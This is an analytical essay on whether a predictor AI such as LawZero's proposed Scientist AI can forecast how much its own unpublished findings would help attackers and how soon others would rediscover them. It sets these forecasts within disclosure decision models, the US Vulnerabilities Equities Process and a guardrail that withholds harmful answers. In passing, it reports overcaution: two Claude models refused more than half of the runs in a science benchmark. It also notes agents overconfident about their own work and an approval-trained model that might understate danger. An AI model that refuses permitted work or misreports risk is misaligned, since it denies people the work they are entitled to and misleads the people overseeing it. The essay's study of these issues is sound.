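# Using a scientific predictor to forecast the uplift and rediscovery time of its own findings

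## What would the predictor be asked to forecast, and why?

Some research results are useful to both attackers and defenders. A precise description of a software flaw can help the software's makers repair it, but it can also help criminals exploit it. Deciding whether to publish such a result involves estimating how much publication would help an attacker and how soon somebody else would find the same thing anyway. AI systems now produce results of this kind, which raises the question of whether the system that made a discovery could also give both estimates as probabilities.

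A *predictor* is a research AI that assigns probabilities to statements and takes no actions of its own. Suppose one assesses thousands of candidate statements about the code of a software library that a large share of the world's web servers use to unpack compressed files. It assigns a probability of 98% to a statement that nobody had thought to check, "this function writes past the end of its memory when the file header is malformed", and an engineer confirms it. The flaw lets anyone who sends such a server a specially built file run commands on it. This result is a *finding*, which is something the predictor has produced, such as a mechanism, a method or a software flaw, that is not yet public.

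The *custodian* is the person or body that controls the predictor and decides what to release. The custodian can publish the flaw, which informs defenders and attackers on the same day. It can tell only the library's maintainers, who then have some weeks to write and distribute a fix. Or it can withhold the finding, which leaves the servers vulnerable to anyone else who discovers the flaw.

AI companies faced choices of this sort in late 2026, though with ordinary frontier models rather than scientific predictors. On 30 November Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an attack on lattice-based encryption, a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The company had first shown drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Two days later, three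 US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies did not name the systems or describe the discoveries (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell how far these overlap with Anthropic's paper. The announcement caused some alarm, but some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026).

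The agencies' statement included rough versions of both guesses, without a probability or date for either. It said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", which is a judgement about how much they help attackers. The agencies also expected such AI capabilities to come into wide use, including by criminals and US adversaries, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). That expectation is close to a judgement that others will catch up.

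### Two questions that can be scored

Nobody can go back a year later and mark "not an immediate threat" right or wrong, because it has no threshold and no deadline. A custodian who wants forecasts it can check has to write both into the question. For the flaw in the library, the wording might be:

- If we release nothing, what is the probability that an independent group publishes this flaw within 12 months?
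- What is the probability that attackers use this flaw to break into at least 100 organisations within 12 months, if we publish today? What is it if we release nothing?

Even with these questions, the custodian has to set some rules beforehand. It needs to decide whether another team has found the same flaw if it reports that the same function crashes but doesn't notice that the crash gives an attacker control of the server. It also needs to decide who counts as independent (a former employee probably doesn't). The first question covers only publication. A criminal group or an intelligence service that finds the flaw will keep quiet about it, so the first independent discovery may come sooner than the first independent paper.

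The second question has a worse problem because the custodian can't both publish and stay silent, so it will see the outcome of only one choice. A trial can partly solve this. One team of testers receives the finding, a second team of similar skill does not, and the predictor forecasts in advance each team's chance of building a working attack within 40 hours. These forecasts are about a laboratory exercise rather than the world's criminals, but someone can score them by the end of the week.

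The second question is about *uplift*, the increase in attackers' chance of success, or in expected harm, that access to a finding causes compared with not having it. Say that a criminal group has a 2% chance of a successful attack on a hospital network this year, and a 7% chance if it can read about the flaw. The uplift is 5 percentage points. If a successful attack would cost 200 million dollars, expected harm rises from 4 million to 14 million dollars, an uplift of 10 million dollars. The same finding can give experts much less uplift than amateurs. A state agency that already had a 60% chance might go to 61%.

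Uplift also differs from scientific importance. One researcher who reviewed Anthropic's lattice attack before its release told NPR that it was surprising "as a theoretical matter". Three independent reviewers nonetheless called it completely impractical, since it needs a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Its present uplift is about zero, so publishing it was easy. It is harder to decide whether to publish the hypothetical flaw in the library, because attackers could exploit it today.

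*Rediscovery time* is the time until someone else independently reaches the same finding. It is best forecast as probabilities for several dates. For example, the predictor might give a 10% chance of rediscovery within three months, 30% within a year and 50% within two years. The median is then two years, but a custodian who plans on two years of secrecy has a 10% chance of losing it within three months.

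Both forecasts are useful only to the extent that their probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. If a predictor gives 200 findings a 10% chance each of rediscovery within a year, about 20 of them should be rediscovered. If 60 are, the forecasts have led the predictor's custodian to think secrets are safer than they are. Good calibration isn't sufficient, though. If outsiders rediscover 20% of all flaws within a year, a predictor that gives every flaw a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which flaws are most urgent.

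### Scientist AI, and how much of it exists

The best-developed design for a predictor of this kind is *Scientist AI*. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal, and his colleagues proposed it in February 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. That June, Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design so far.

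A user gives the system a statement *y* and some context *x*, and it returns Q(*y* | *x*), the estimated probability that *y* is true. Training pushes this estimate towards the Bayesian *posterior*, the probability that follows from a prior and the available data by Bayes' rule. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that another team is examining the library, which is odds of 1 to 9. Then a burst of odd bug reports arrives, which is four times as likely if such a team exists as if it doesn't. The odds become 4 to 9, and the posterior is about 31%. Scientist AI is supposed to approximate this updating across a huge set of statements in ordinary language, where nobody could do the calculations exactly.

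The design differs from a chatbot asked the same question in two ways. First, most text enters the training data as a record that somebody made a claim, with the source and date attached, and the predictor must assign its own probability to the claim being true. If the library's maintainers write that nobody is attacking their users, the data records only that they wrote it. Second, training never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after its answers go out. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance, and it is the main reason the design looks attractive for decisions about disclosure. A model that learned from users' approval could easily come to understate the danger of results its users want to publish. The predictor should not have this incentive if training works as intended.

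For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, and the predictor evaluates them and averages over the results. For rediscovery, these might include "two university groups are running automated tests on this library" or "a competing model of similar strength comes out before June". The custodian could read and dispute each statement, which a percentage alone would not allow. Ordinary, auditable code around the predictor controls which answers are released. It includes a *guardrail* that withholds an answer when the predictor forecasts that releasing it would raise the risk of a named harm too much.

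The design's safety argument covers less than a custodian would need. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean calibrated and non-strategic, and they accept that an honest predictor can be wrong because of thin data, a bad prior or too little computation. Their theorem concerns hidden goals inside the predictor and addresses harms that require many coordinated errors. They place honest mistakes and deliberate human misuse outside its scope. But a single honest error in a forecast can lead to a bad decision to publish, and the people who would then exploit the flaw are human misusers. So even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem gives the custodian some reason to think that the predictor isn't scheming, but very little reason to think that its 10% estimate is accurate.

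LawZero had not publicly reported a trained Scientist AI by late November 2026. The July paper sets out requirements for the step that sorts claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm for it, and it lists empirical validation as future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the paper, describes a formal case that rests on assumptions, with experiments proposed to test them. It also lists cybersecurity as a field in which the system should help with discoveries, so a finding like the flaw in the library is within its intended use. Later in July LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing for training and evaluating "core components" at scale, and in September LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany for a system that "is being developed". On 25 November,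 LawZero's research page listed experiments on existing open models, including a study of whether they can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a rather promotional article from the same month, says LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, with monitoring other AI systems as the first job. LawZero may well have prototypes it hasn't described, but for now all public evidence about forecasts of uplift or rediscovery has to come from other models.

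### Why ask the model at all?

A custodian could put both questions to a panel of human experts instead, and for many findings it should. One reason to ask the predictor is that it may be the only party that understands the finding. If the flaw depends on an interaction between parts of the code that no engineer has fully traced, experts can confirm that the attack works without knowing much about how hard it would be for someone else to find. This is still more of a future concern than a present one. Outside cryptographers evidently understood Anthropic's lattice attack well enough to judge it impractical.

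Secrecy is another reason to ask the model, since every expert the custodian consults is one more person who knows about the finding. Word of the lattice result reached other researchers after a workshop at MIT in mid-November, according to NPR, and the paper appeared after days of speculation that AI companies were withholding something that could make modern cryptography useless. The finding was much less serious than the rumour, but the leak would have mattered more if the finding had been worse. Asking the model doesn't require telling anyone else, though the finding could still be stolen. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that thieves might take unpublished attack methods from the AI companies themselves.

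A model can also handle more findings than a panel of experts can. If a custodian's predictor finds 400 flaws a month, five experts who each need two days per flaw would have to spend 4,000 working days every month assessing them. A model can forecast all 400 in an afternoon, in the same format, which also builds up the long run of comparable forecasts needed to measure calibration.

These reasons hold only if the model answers. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) is a collection of experiments whose outcomes stay hidden until a model has committed to a prediction. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, declined on safety grounds to finish more than half of their runs, and most of the refusals came on tasks from chemistry, biology and medicine. As a result, only 28 tasks had scores from all thirteen model configurations, while 94 had scores from the other eleven.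 If a custodian uses a commercial model as a stand-in for Scientist AI, the model may decline the questions that matter most.

There are two reasons to doubt the answers it does get. The first is limited calibration. In the experiments of *The Little Scientist* (2026), AI agents wrote algorithms and stated in advance a range in which they expected each algorithm's score to fall. The real score fell within that range 32% to 61% of the time, depending on which of five versions of the set-up was used. In four of the five, most misses fell below the range, so the agents were too optimistic about their own work. Their calibration also didn't improve as a run went on. These percentages don't carry over to the predictor, because predicting a test score is very different from predicting what criminals will do, and the agents weren't trained to match a posterior. The results are still discouraging,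 because the agents could see their errors as they went along, whereas a forecast about rediscovery takes months to resolve and one about the uplift of a finding that stays secret may never resolve.

The other doubt is that the assessment is circular. The same system produces the finding and assesses how dangerous and how obvious it is, so an error in its understanding of the finding may also affect the assessment. *AI Safety* (2026), which treats Scientist AI as one layer in a wider set of safeguards, recommends supplementing the predictor's assessments with controls that are at least partly independent of it. That seems right, though each human reviewer the custodian brings in makes the finding less secret, and secrecy was a reason for asking the model.

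Nobody appears to have published a test or a detailed proposal of the full scheme, in which a predictor forecasts the uplift and rediscovery time of its own unpublished findings and a custodian acts on the forecasts. The closest work on harm is the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, which compares releasing an answer with withholding it, but its formula has no separate output for when others will make the same finding. For rediscovery, *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) provides a benchmark for the related skill of forecasting the direction of published research. The benchmark is retrospective, because the papers already existed when the models made their forecasts, and a model may have seen some of them, or traces of them, in training. A stricter version would freeze the model, prompts and forecasts under a timestamp, wait for new papers to appear,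 and then score the forecasts under rules fixed beforehand. The paper describes that experiment as a possible future release.

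## How would the two forecasts change a decision to publish?

A custodian that has both forecasts still needs a way to combine them. A small calculation illustrates how they interact, though its numbers are invented and it leaves out a good deal that matters in practice.

### A small decision model

Suppose that attackers who know about the flaw in the file-unpacking library cause harm at a rate of *u* = 10 million dollars a year until a defence is in place. If the custodian publishes, attackers and everyone who can help fix the flaw learn of it at once, and the servers are safe after one year. Publishing therefore costs *u*, or 10 million dollars.

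If the custodian withholds the flaw, a small team has to build a defence in private, which takes *D* = 2 years. The harm is zero unless an attacker independently finds the flaw in that time. If one finds it after six months, the servers stay exposed for the remaining eighteen months, and the harm is 15 million dollars.

Averaging over these cases requires a probability for each possible date of rediscovery. The simplest choice is an exponential distribution, in which the chance of rediscovery in the coming month is always the same, however long the secret has already lasted. It has a single parameter, the mean rediscovery time *m*. The chance that someone has found the flaw by time *t* is 1 − exp(−*t*/*m*). Adding up that chance from today until *D* gives the expected time for which attackers have the flaw and the defence isn't ready. Multiplying by *u* gives the expected harm from withholding:

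*u* × [*D* − *m*(1 − exp(−*D*/*m*))]

| Mean rediscovery time *m* | Chance of rediscovery within 12 months | Expected harm if withheld (million dollars) | Expected harm if published (million dollars) | Safer option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 86% | 15.1 | 10 | Publish |
| 1.25 years | 55% | 10.0 | 10 | Tie |
| 3 years | 28% | 5.4 | 10 | Withhold |
| 7 years | 13% | 2.6 | 10 | Withhold |

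The two options tie when *m* is about 1.25 years, which corresponds to a roughly 55% chance of rediscovery within a year. A custodian with these defence times should publish if it thinks the chance is higher than that, and otherwise withhold.

The size of *u* doesn't affect this choice, because both costs are multiples of *u* and it cancels from the comparison. If the flaw were ten times as harmful, publishing would cost 100 million dollars and withholding at *m* = 3 would cost 54 million. This is a little surprising, since people often assume that a more dangerous finding makes a stronger case for secrecy.

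The decision also depends on the defence times, which neither forecast covers. If the private team could finish in one year, withholding would be safer at any rediscovery time, because publishing would give attackers the flaw without speeding up the defence. If the team needed four years, the break-even point would rise from 1.25 to about 6.6 years.

Uplift becomes relevant once publication has some other value, such as a treatment that other laboratories could develop from a biological mechanism. If withholding loses a benefit *b*, then at *m* = 3 withholding costs 0.54*u* + *b* and publishing costs *u*, so withholding is better only if 0.46*u* exceeds *b*. When *u* is 10 million dollars, *b* must be less than 4.6 million. If *b* is 6 million, the custodian should publish, even though withholding is safer. If *u* is 100 million and *b* is still 6 million, the custodian should withhold.

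In this model, rediscovery time determines which option is safer, and uplift determines whether the gain in safety is worth the loss. This suggests forecasting rediscovery time first, because if rediscovery is likely to come quickly, publishing is both safer and more useful, and the custodian doesn't need the uplift forecast.

The decision doesn't always require an exact date either. A forecast of 3 years leads to the same decision as a perfect forecast if rediscovery actually takes 7 years, but it raises the loss from $10 million to $15.1 million if rediscovery takes six months. Sometimes a lower bound is enough. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes a dilemma in which researchers know that attackers will need at least a year to get a working exploit, but not when, or whether, they will get one after that. With a private defence due in two years, attackers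 would have at most one year to do harm, so withholding would be at least as safe as publishing, whatever the mean time to an exploit.

### What the model leaves out

Custodians usually have options besides publishing and withholding, and for software they most often tell the maintainers first and everyone else later. Suppose the year's delay after publication consists of three months to write a fix and nine months for server owners to install it. If the custodian tells only the maintainers, attackers can get the flaw during the first three months only by finding it themselves. Once the fix is out, they can study it and attack whoever hasn't installed it. Expected harm is then 8.0 million dollars at *m* = 0.5, less than from either publishing or withholding. At *m* = 3 it is 7.6 million, still more than under complete secrecy. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a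 plan of this kind, OpenAI's five-stage response to flaws that AI finds, in which the maintainers decide who learns first.

Partial disclosure works only if the secret holds for those three months. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents started from a rough idea of a flaw and found an exploit before the public patch came out. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports a worse case from spring 2026. Researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors on a flaw named Dirty Frag. Within hours, third parties who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch ready. The article draws on a blog post by security analyst Himanshu Anand, who chose his examples to argue that the usual disclosure process no longer works. His examples show that embargoes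 can fail very quickly, but not how often they do.

The length of an embargo also affects how fast the fix arrives. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a public body that sets a protected period for the software maker, and the length of that period influences the speed and quality of the patch. A custodian that treats *D* as constant misses the chance to shorten it by setting a deadline.

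Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, doubts in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that secrecy still helps much, because attackers can ask their own language model instead of reading a disclosure. In the decision model this would put *m* close to zero, and withholding would cost nearly 20 million dollars. But Valsorda also says that the hard part now is working out which of the many flaws a model reports are real, and that attackers probably have the same difficulty. Publishing a flaw that an engineer has confirmed would spare them that work, so it could give them real uplift even if they all have capable models.

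#### Who rediscovers the flaw

The model treats every rediscoverer as an attacker. If instead the first person to find the flaw always published it, work on a public defence would start that day, so attackers would have at most a year and withholding couldn't cost more than publishing would have. At *m* = 0.5, withholding would cost 9.4 million dollars instead of 15.1 million. So the safety case for publishing depends on attackers who find the flaw and keep it secret.

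When Anand reported a flaw in an online shop in April 2026, he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks, according to The Decoder. He asked how many others had found it without reporting it. Eleven reports make it quite likely that some had, but they don't show how many.

The model also assumes that one secret group does as much harm per year as all attackers do after publication, which is too pessimistic for most flaws. At *m* = 0.5, publishing is safer only if the secret group would do at least two thirds as much harm per year as all attackers would after publication. If it would do less than half as much, withholding is safer at any rediscovery time, because the exposure can't last more than two years. With two different harm rates, *u* no longer cancels, so the uplift forecast can change which option is safer.

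#### Rare disasters and uneven rediscovery

Harm is also spread very unevenly across findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports an analysis of the first half of 2026 by the security company VulnCheck. Of 1,061 flaws that people found with AI assistance, only 14 (1.3%) had confirmed exploitation. This count will miss some undetected attacks, but most findings probably lead to little or no harm.

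A value of *u* = 10 million dollars may represent a 1% yearly chance of a billion-dollar disaster. If the true chance is 3%, *u* should be 30 million, and a custodian would need outcomes from hundreds of similar findings to notice the error. The custodian may also reasonably refuse to treat a 1% chance of losing a billion dollars as equivalent to a certain loss of 10 million. Because *u* is an average, it is the same in both cases, so the predictor should report the chance of very large losses separately.

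The two forecasts are related. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that outsiders rediscover severe flaws in the web browsers Chromium and Firefox more often than mild ones. This may be partly because severe flaws earn higher rewards. A custodian that applies one average rediscovery time to all its findings would then overestimate how long its most dangerous findings will stay secret.

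Finally, the exponential distribution assumes that the chance of rediscovery stays constant, but in practice it changes. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, points out that researchers talk to each other and sometimes search in the same places. Even a casual remark about interesting problems in a product can lead someone else to examine it. The release of a stronger AI model could have the same effect on thousands of products at once. The custodian should therefore ask for a new forecast after such events, rather than assume that a secret kept for a year will last another.

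### How much would attackers have learned anyway?

The decision model reduces many factors to *u*, *m* and the two defence times. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes those factors more fully. It was written after a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator whose largest versions OpenAI held back in early 2019 for fear of misuse. Both sides had borrowed arguments from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to know when those arguments apply to other fields.

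Their first factor on the attackers' side is what they call counterfactual possession, the chance that attackers would get the knowledge without the publication. Attackers might discover it themselves, learn it from other attackers, or read it in someone else's paper. Even if they wouldn't, publication helps them only if they can understand and use the knowledge. That depends on whether they read research, how much further work and money an attack needs, and whether knowledge meant for defence also helps attackers. The design of a detection system, for example, can help them evade it.

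Publication therefore gives the most help to attackers of middling ability, who can use a finding but couldn't have made it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". A state agency may be above it, because the agency would find the flaw anyway, and an amateur may be below it. Who falls in the range also depends on the form of the release. A scientific insight helps skilled groups that were close to finding it, while working code helps people who could never have written it. A single uplift figure averages over all these attackers, so the custodian needs separate figures for different groups and different versions of the release.

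The framework's factors for defenders are whether they would have found the knowledge anyway, how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether a solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. These factors determine the defence times in the decision model. Software flaws can be fixed quickly, since makers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet. Flaws in locks take longer to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand. Shevlane and Dafoe also mention viruses that resist vaccination and, as an extreme case, uranium enrichment in the 1960s, where a centrifuge design would have helped people build bombs but not shelters.

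In the decision model, withholding is always safer if no defence will ever arrive, because publishing starts the harm today and withholding postpones it by *m* years on average. Over a long period, withholding saves about *u* × *m*. With *u* at 10 million dollars a year, that is 5 million dollars if *m* is six months and 30 million if it is three years. Rediscovery time therefore affects how much safer withholding is, but not which option is safer. The custodian can then compare that gain in safety with the lost benefit *b*. It has to ask whether a defence is possible before it can interpret either forecast.

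#### Should publication by others count?

Researchers often defend a risky paper by arguing that another group will soon publish the same thing, and a custodian would naturally use a rediscovery forecast to make the same argument. This conflicts with one part of the framework. Shevlane and Dafoe think the argument should not count, and would have researchers ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

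Suppose five laboratories have each found the same way to make a virus more dangerous, and each expects another to publish within a year. If all five conclude that secrecy is pointless, the method will be public within days, even though every one of them might have preferred that it stay secret. Each laboratory could use a predictor's correct forecast of early publication as an excuse to publish.

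The objection to this rule is that a single custodian can't decide when others in its field publish. If a rival's paper on the library flaw is due next month and the rival won't wait, ignoring that paper would deprive the maintainers of a month's warning. The rule seems right for findings with no good defence, where delay is valuable and a few laboratories might coordinate. It is less convincing for fixable software flaws. A custodian can ask for two forecasts, one for discovery by attackers and one for publication by other researchers, and then decide whether the second should count.

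Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend judging the line of research a paper belongs to, not only the paper. Some people thought GPT-2 was harmless because its output was hard to steer, but later work soon began to remove that limitation. Later work could also raise the uplift of a finding whose present uplift is close to zero, such as Anthropic's lattice attack. An uplift question should therefore cover attacks that use follow-up work as well as those that use the finding as it stands.

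### The questions the US government asks

The US government has made decisions of this kind for years. Its intelligence agencies discover or buy software flaws they could use for spying, and officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to keep a flaw secret or tell the software's maker. In April 2014, during a dispute over Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used OpenSSL encryption software, White House cybersecurity coordinator Michael Daniel published nine questions he wanted answered before an agency withheld a flaw.

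Two of the questions in *Heartbleed* (Daniel, 2014) are close to the two forecasts. One is how much harm a hostile state or criminal group could do if it knew about the flaw. The other is "How likely is it that someone else will discover the vulnerability?" Other questions, about how widely people use the affected system and whether anyone can patch it, bear on harm and on the defence times.

The harm question leaves out what attackers could do without the flaw, so a high answer needn't mean high uplift. The discovery question has no deadline, but the deadline matters a lot in the decision model. If the chance of rediscovery within one year is 55%, the two options are equal. If the chance is 55% within ten years, the mean time to rediscovery is about 12.5 years, and withholding costs only 1.5 million dollars. Daniel also wrote that there were "no hard and fast rules" for weighing the answers.

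His list does contain one consideration that the decision model lacks, whether the government would notice someone else exploiting the flaw. A custodian that noticed immediately could publish the same day. That would limit attackers to a year at most, and at *m* = 0.5 it would reduce the expected cost of withholding from 15.1 to 9.4 million dollars. Withholding has this advantage because a custodian can reverse it, unlike publication.

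The U.S. government published a charter for the process, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), which makes disclosure the default "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. In the decision model, the government's *b* has the opposite sign to a scientific custodian's, because the government gives up intelligence by disclosing, while a laboratory gives up scientific and practical benefits by withholding. A laboratory can ask the same questions as the government, but it may need to report immediately a flaw that an intelligence agency would have good reason to keep secret.

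There is little public data on the results. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that 39 flaws were disclosed in fiscal year 2023. Ten of them came from reconsidering cases that began in earlier years, so officials do sometimes reverse a decision to withhold. The report also states that the number patched is unknown, so outsiders can't tell how often disclosure led to a defence, which is the main reason for disclosing.

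Older data on how long software flaws last favour secrecy more than recent data do. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* cites earlier data on flaws from a private seller, which generally lasted seven years or more before someone reported them or a new version of the software happened to remove them. With a mean of seven years, the decision model puts the cost of withholding at 2.6 million dollars and the cost of publishing at 10 million. Eleven reports of one flaw in six weeks would instead favour publishing. Neither figure is typical of all flaws, but a custodian that relied on the older one today could keep secrets for far too long.

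Theft can also end a secret early. The National Security Agency kept a Windows flaw secret for years and built a tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, and the WannaCry malware soon used it against hospitals and businesses that hadn't installed Microsoft's fix. In the decision model, *m* should therefore stand for the time until attackers get the finding by any route, including theft.

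Daniel now argues, with Jason Healey in *After the Flood* (2026), that the many flaws AI will soon help find require a different procedure for deciding which ones to keep. Official figures suggest one reason. The process led to 39 disclosures in a year, while a predictor that found 400 flaws a month would give officials more than that number to consider every three days.

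## How can a predictor estimate the effect of releasing its own answer?

The custodian in the decision model asked for two forecasts and then combined them. The guardrail in Scientist AI directly compares releasing an answer with releasing nothing, by having the predictor estimate the probability of a harmful event, *H*, in each case.

Bengio and colleagues designed the guardrail for a system that answers one query after another, but it can assess other actions in the same way, including publishing a finding. The finding needn't come from Scientist AI. LawZero intends the predictor to check other AI systems' responses and block harmful ones, so a custodian could one day use it to check an ordinary frontier model's findings.

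For the flaw in the file-unpacking library, *H* might be "a cyberattack shuts down most of the country's hospitals within the next 12 months".

### Publishing as an intervention

Forecasting what an action will cause is different from updating on news that someone has taken it. Suppose the predictor gives a 30% chance that the library's maintainers already have a fix nearly ready but haven't told anyone. People often publish a flaw only when a fix is close, so a report that somebody had published this one could reasonably raise the estimate to, say, 80%. But a custodian who publishes the flaw today doesn't make it any more likely that the maintainers already had a fix nearly ready.

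Confusing the two could lead to a bad decision. Suppose the probability of *H* after publication is 0.06% if a fix is nearly ready and 0.26% if it isn't. If there is a 30% chance that a fix is nearly ready, the average is 0.20%. A predictor that treated the custodian's decision to publish as evidence of a fix, and so raised that chance to 80%, would report 0.10%, half the real risk.

Causal models mark this difference with the notation do(). Q(*H* | published) is the probability of *H* after learning that publication happened, for whatever reason. Q(*H* | do(publish)) is the probability of *H* if someone steps in and publishes, regardless of what would normally have led to publication. Bengio and colleagues apply do() to the system's own answers. They distinguish the predictor's estimate from the number the system releases, and include a special value for releasing nothing. Adding do(release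 98%) to a question can change the probabilities the predictor gives to future events, but it must not change those it gives to past events, so the 30% must stay at 30%.

A predictor has to learn to estimate the effect of releasing its own answer. Bengio and colleagues suggest generating training questions in do() notation from parts of causal models. They also suggest setting up small artificial situations in which a released forecast affects the outcome, and adding the results to the training data.

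The design also requires every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event, so the predictor must forecast the effects of publication from what it has learned about the past. This is a safe assumption for the laws of physics but less safe for a regularity such as "criminals need weeks to turn a published flaw into an attack", which AI tools can overturn within a year. The predictor would have to learn what made the attacks slow, such as a shortage of skilled programmers, and detect when that no longer applies.

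### The guardrail's calculation

The system first chooses the answer it would release, here 98%. That number should still be the predictor's estimate after accounting for the effects of releasing it. The predictor then estimates *H* twice, once with do(release) and once with do(abstain). The two questions are otherwise identical and share the context *c*, which includes the original query and can include earlier queries.

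The guardrail compares the two estimates as *log-odds*. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 0.2% about −6.21, and 0.1% about −6.91. For rare events the odds almost equal the probability, so the difference in log-odds depends mainly on the ratio between the two risks, and doubling a small risk always adds about 0.7.

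Writing logit for log-odds, the increase in risk is

Δ = max(0, logit Q(*H* | *c*, do(release)) − logit Q(*H* | *c*, do(abstain)))

The system withholds the answer if Δ is at least α, a threshold its designers choose. With an α of 0.3, for instance, it withholds any answer that would raise the odds of *H* by 35% or more. If the probability of *H* is 0.2% with release and 0.1% without, Δ is 0.69, so the system withholds the answer.

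Bengio and colleagues want α to be low enough to allow for errors in the estimates. Even small errors can matter a lot when events are rare. Their argument for the predictor's accuracy concerns the absolute gap between its estimate and the ideal posterior, and a gap of 0.05 percentage points would be excellent for most purposes. But with a gap that size, the ideal posterior could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25% when the predictor reports 0.2%, and from 0.05% to 0.15% when it reports 0.1%, so the correct Δ could be anywhere from 0 to 1.6. The design requires training to give real weight to questions about harm, which should help. Bengio and colleagues also propose, as future work, estimating the predictor's error separately and using that estimate to adjust the threshold.

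### Where rediscovery enters

The abstention estimate is the probability of *H* if the custodian stays silent. It has to include the chance that attackers find the flaw themselves, so a short rediscovery time raises the estimate and reduces Δ.

Suppose that the probability of *H* is 0.1% if attackers never learn of the flaw and 0.2% if the custodian publishes it. Suppose also that early rediscovery by attackers is as bad as publication. The result then depends on how likely early rediscovery is:

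| Chance that attackers soon find the flaw | *H* if released | *H* if withheld | Δ | Result with α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.69 | Withhold |
| 20% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 0.51 | Withhold |
| 50% | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.29 | Release |
| 80% | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.11 | Release |

The result changes at a chance of about 48%. The finding is equally dangerous in every row, but the custodian achieves less by staying silent in each successive row.

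The speed of repair also affects both estimates, since publication lets more people work on a defence. If publishing would lower the risk overall, the difference is negative, the formula sets Δ to zero, and the system releases the answer. But Δ is also zero when publication makes no difference, so a custodian who sees only Δ can't tell that a finding is urgent.

Counting rediscovery this way also gives weight to the argument that others will publish soon anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe wanted laboratories to ignore. If five laboratories with the same finding each use this guardrail, each abstention estimate may be about 0.18%, and all five systems then allow release. Each calculation is correct, so better forecasting wouldn't prevent this. The laboratories would have to agree on a common policy, or calculate Δ for all five acting together.

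### Why ask for the two forecasts separately?

Even if the guardrail already accounts for rediscovery, a custodian should still ask for uplift and rediscovery time, partly because very different situations can produce the same Δ. Suppose a second finding barely helps attackers, and publishing it would raise the probability of *H* from 0.1% to 0.112%. Its Δ is 0.11, the same as for the library flaw when attackers have an 80% chance of finding it soon. The custodian can publish the second finding and do nothing more. With the library flaw, the country's hospitals are in nearly as much danger if the custodian stays silent as if it publishes, so someone needs to start repairing servers immediately.

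When the system withholds a finding, the two forecasts also justify different responses. High uplift is a reason to look for a less dangerous version to release, such as one that names the affected function but leaves out how to trigger the flaw. A short rediscovery time is a reason to speed up the defence and set a date for reconsidering the decision to withhold. If uplift is high and rediscovery is likely to take years, the custodian has time to build a defence in private.

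The separate forecasts are also easier to check. Nobody can observe Δ, because the custodian sees the outcome of only one choice, and testing even one of the two estimates would take a very long record. Over 1,000 findings, a 0.1% risk leads to about one disaster and a 0.2% risk to about two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But a few dozen withheld findings can be enough to expose badly wrong forecasts of publication by others, and trials with two teams of testers can do the same for forecasts of uplift.

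The same predictor can estimate both rediscovery and uplift. For rediscovery, the custodian asks for the probability that another group publishes the flaw within 12 months, given do(abstain). Uplift is harder because the comparison requires a world in which attackers don't get the finding by another route. Adding "and nobody else finds the flaw" to the question would again confuse news with action, because the absence of other discoverers is also evidence that few criminals are interested in the library. The predictor would then lower the baseline and overestimate the uplift. A question about a trial avoids this problem because the organisers decide which team receives the finding.

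### Splitting up an uplift question

A single figure for uplift is hard to dispute, and the custodian can't tell from it what to do about the uplift. The Explainer can help by proposing intermediate statements and how they depend on each other, for instance as a chain. The predictor assigns each statement a probability, uses it to sample whether the statement is true, and answers the original question as if the sampled values were facts. The system then averages the answers over several sets of statements.

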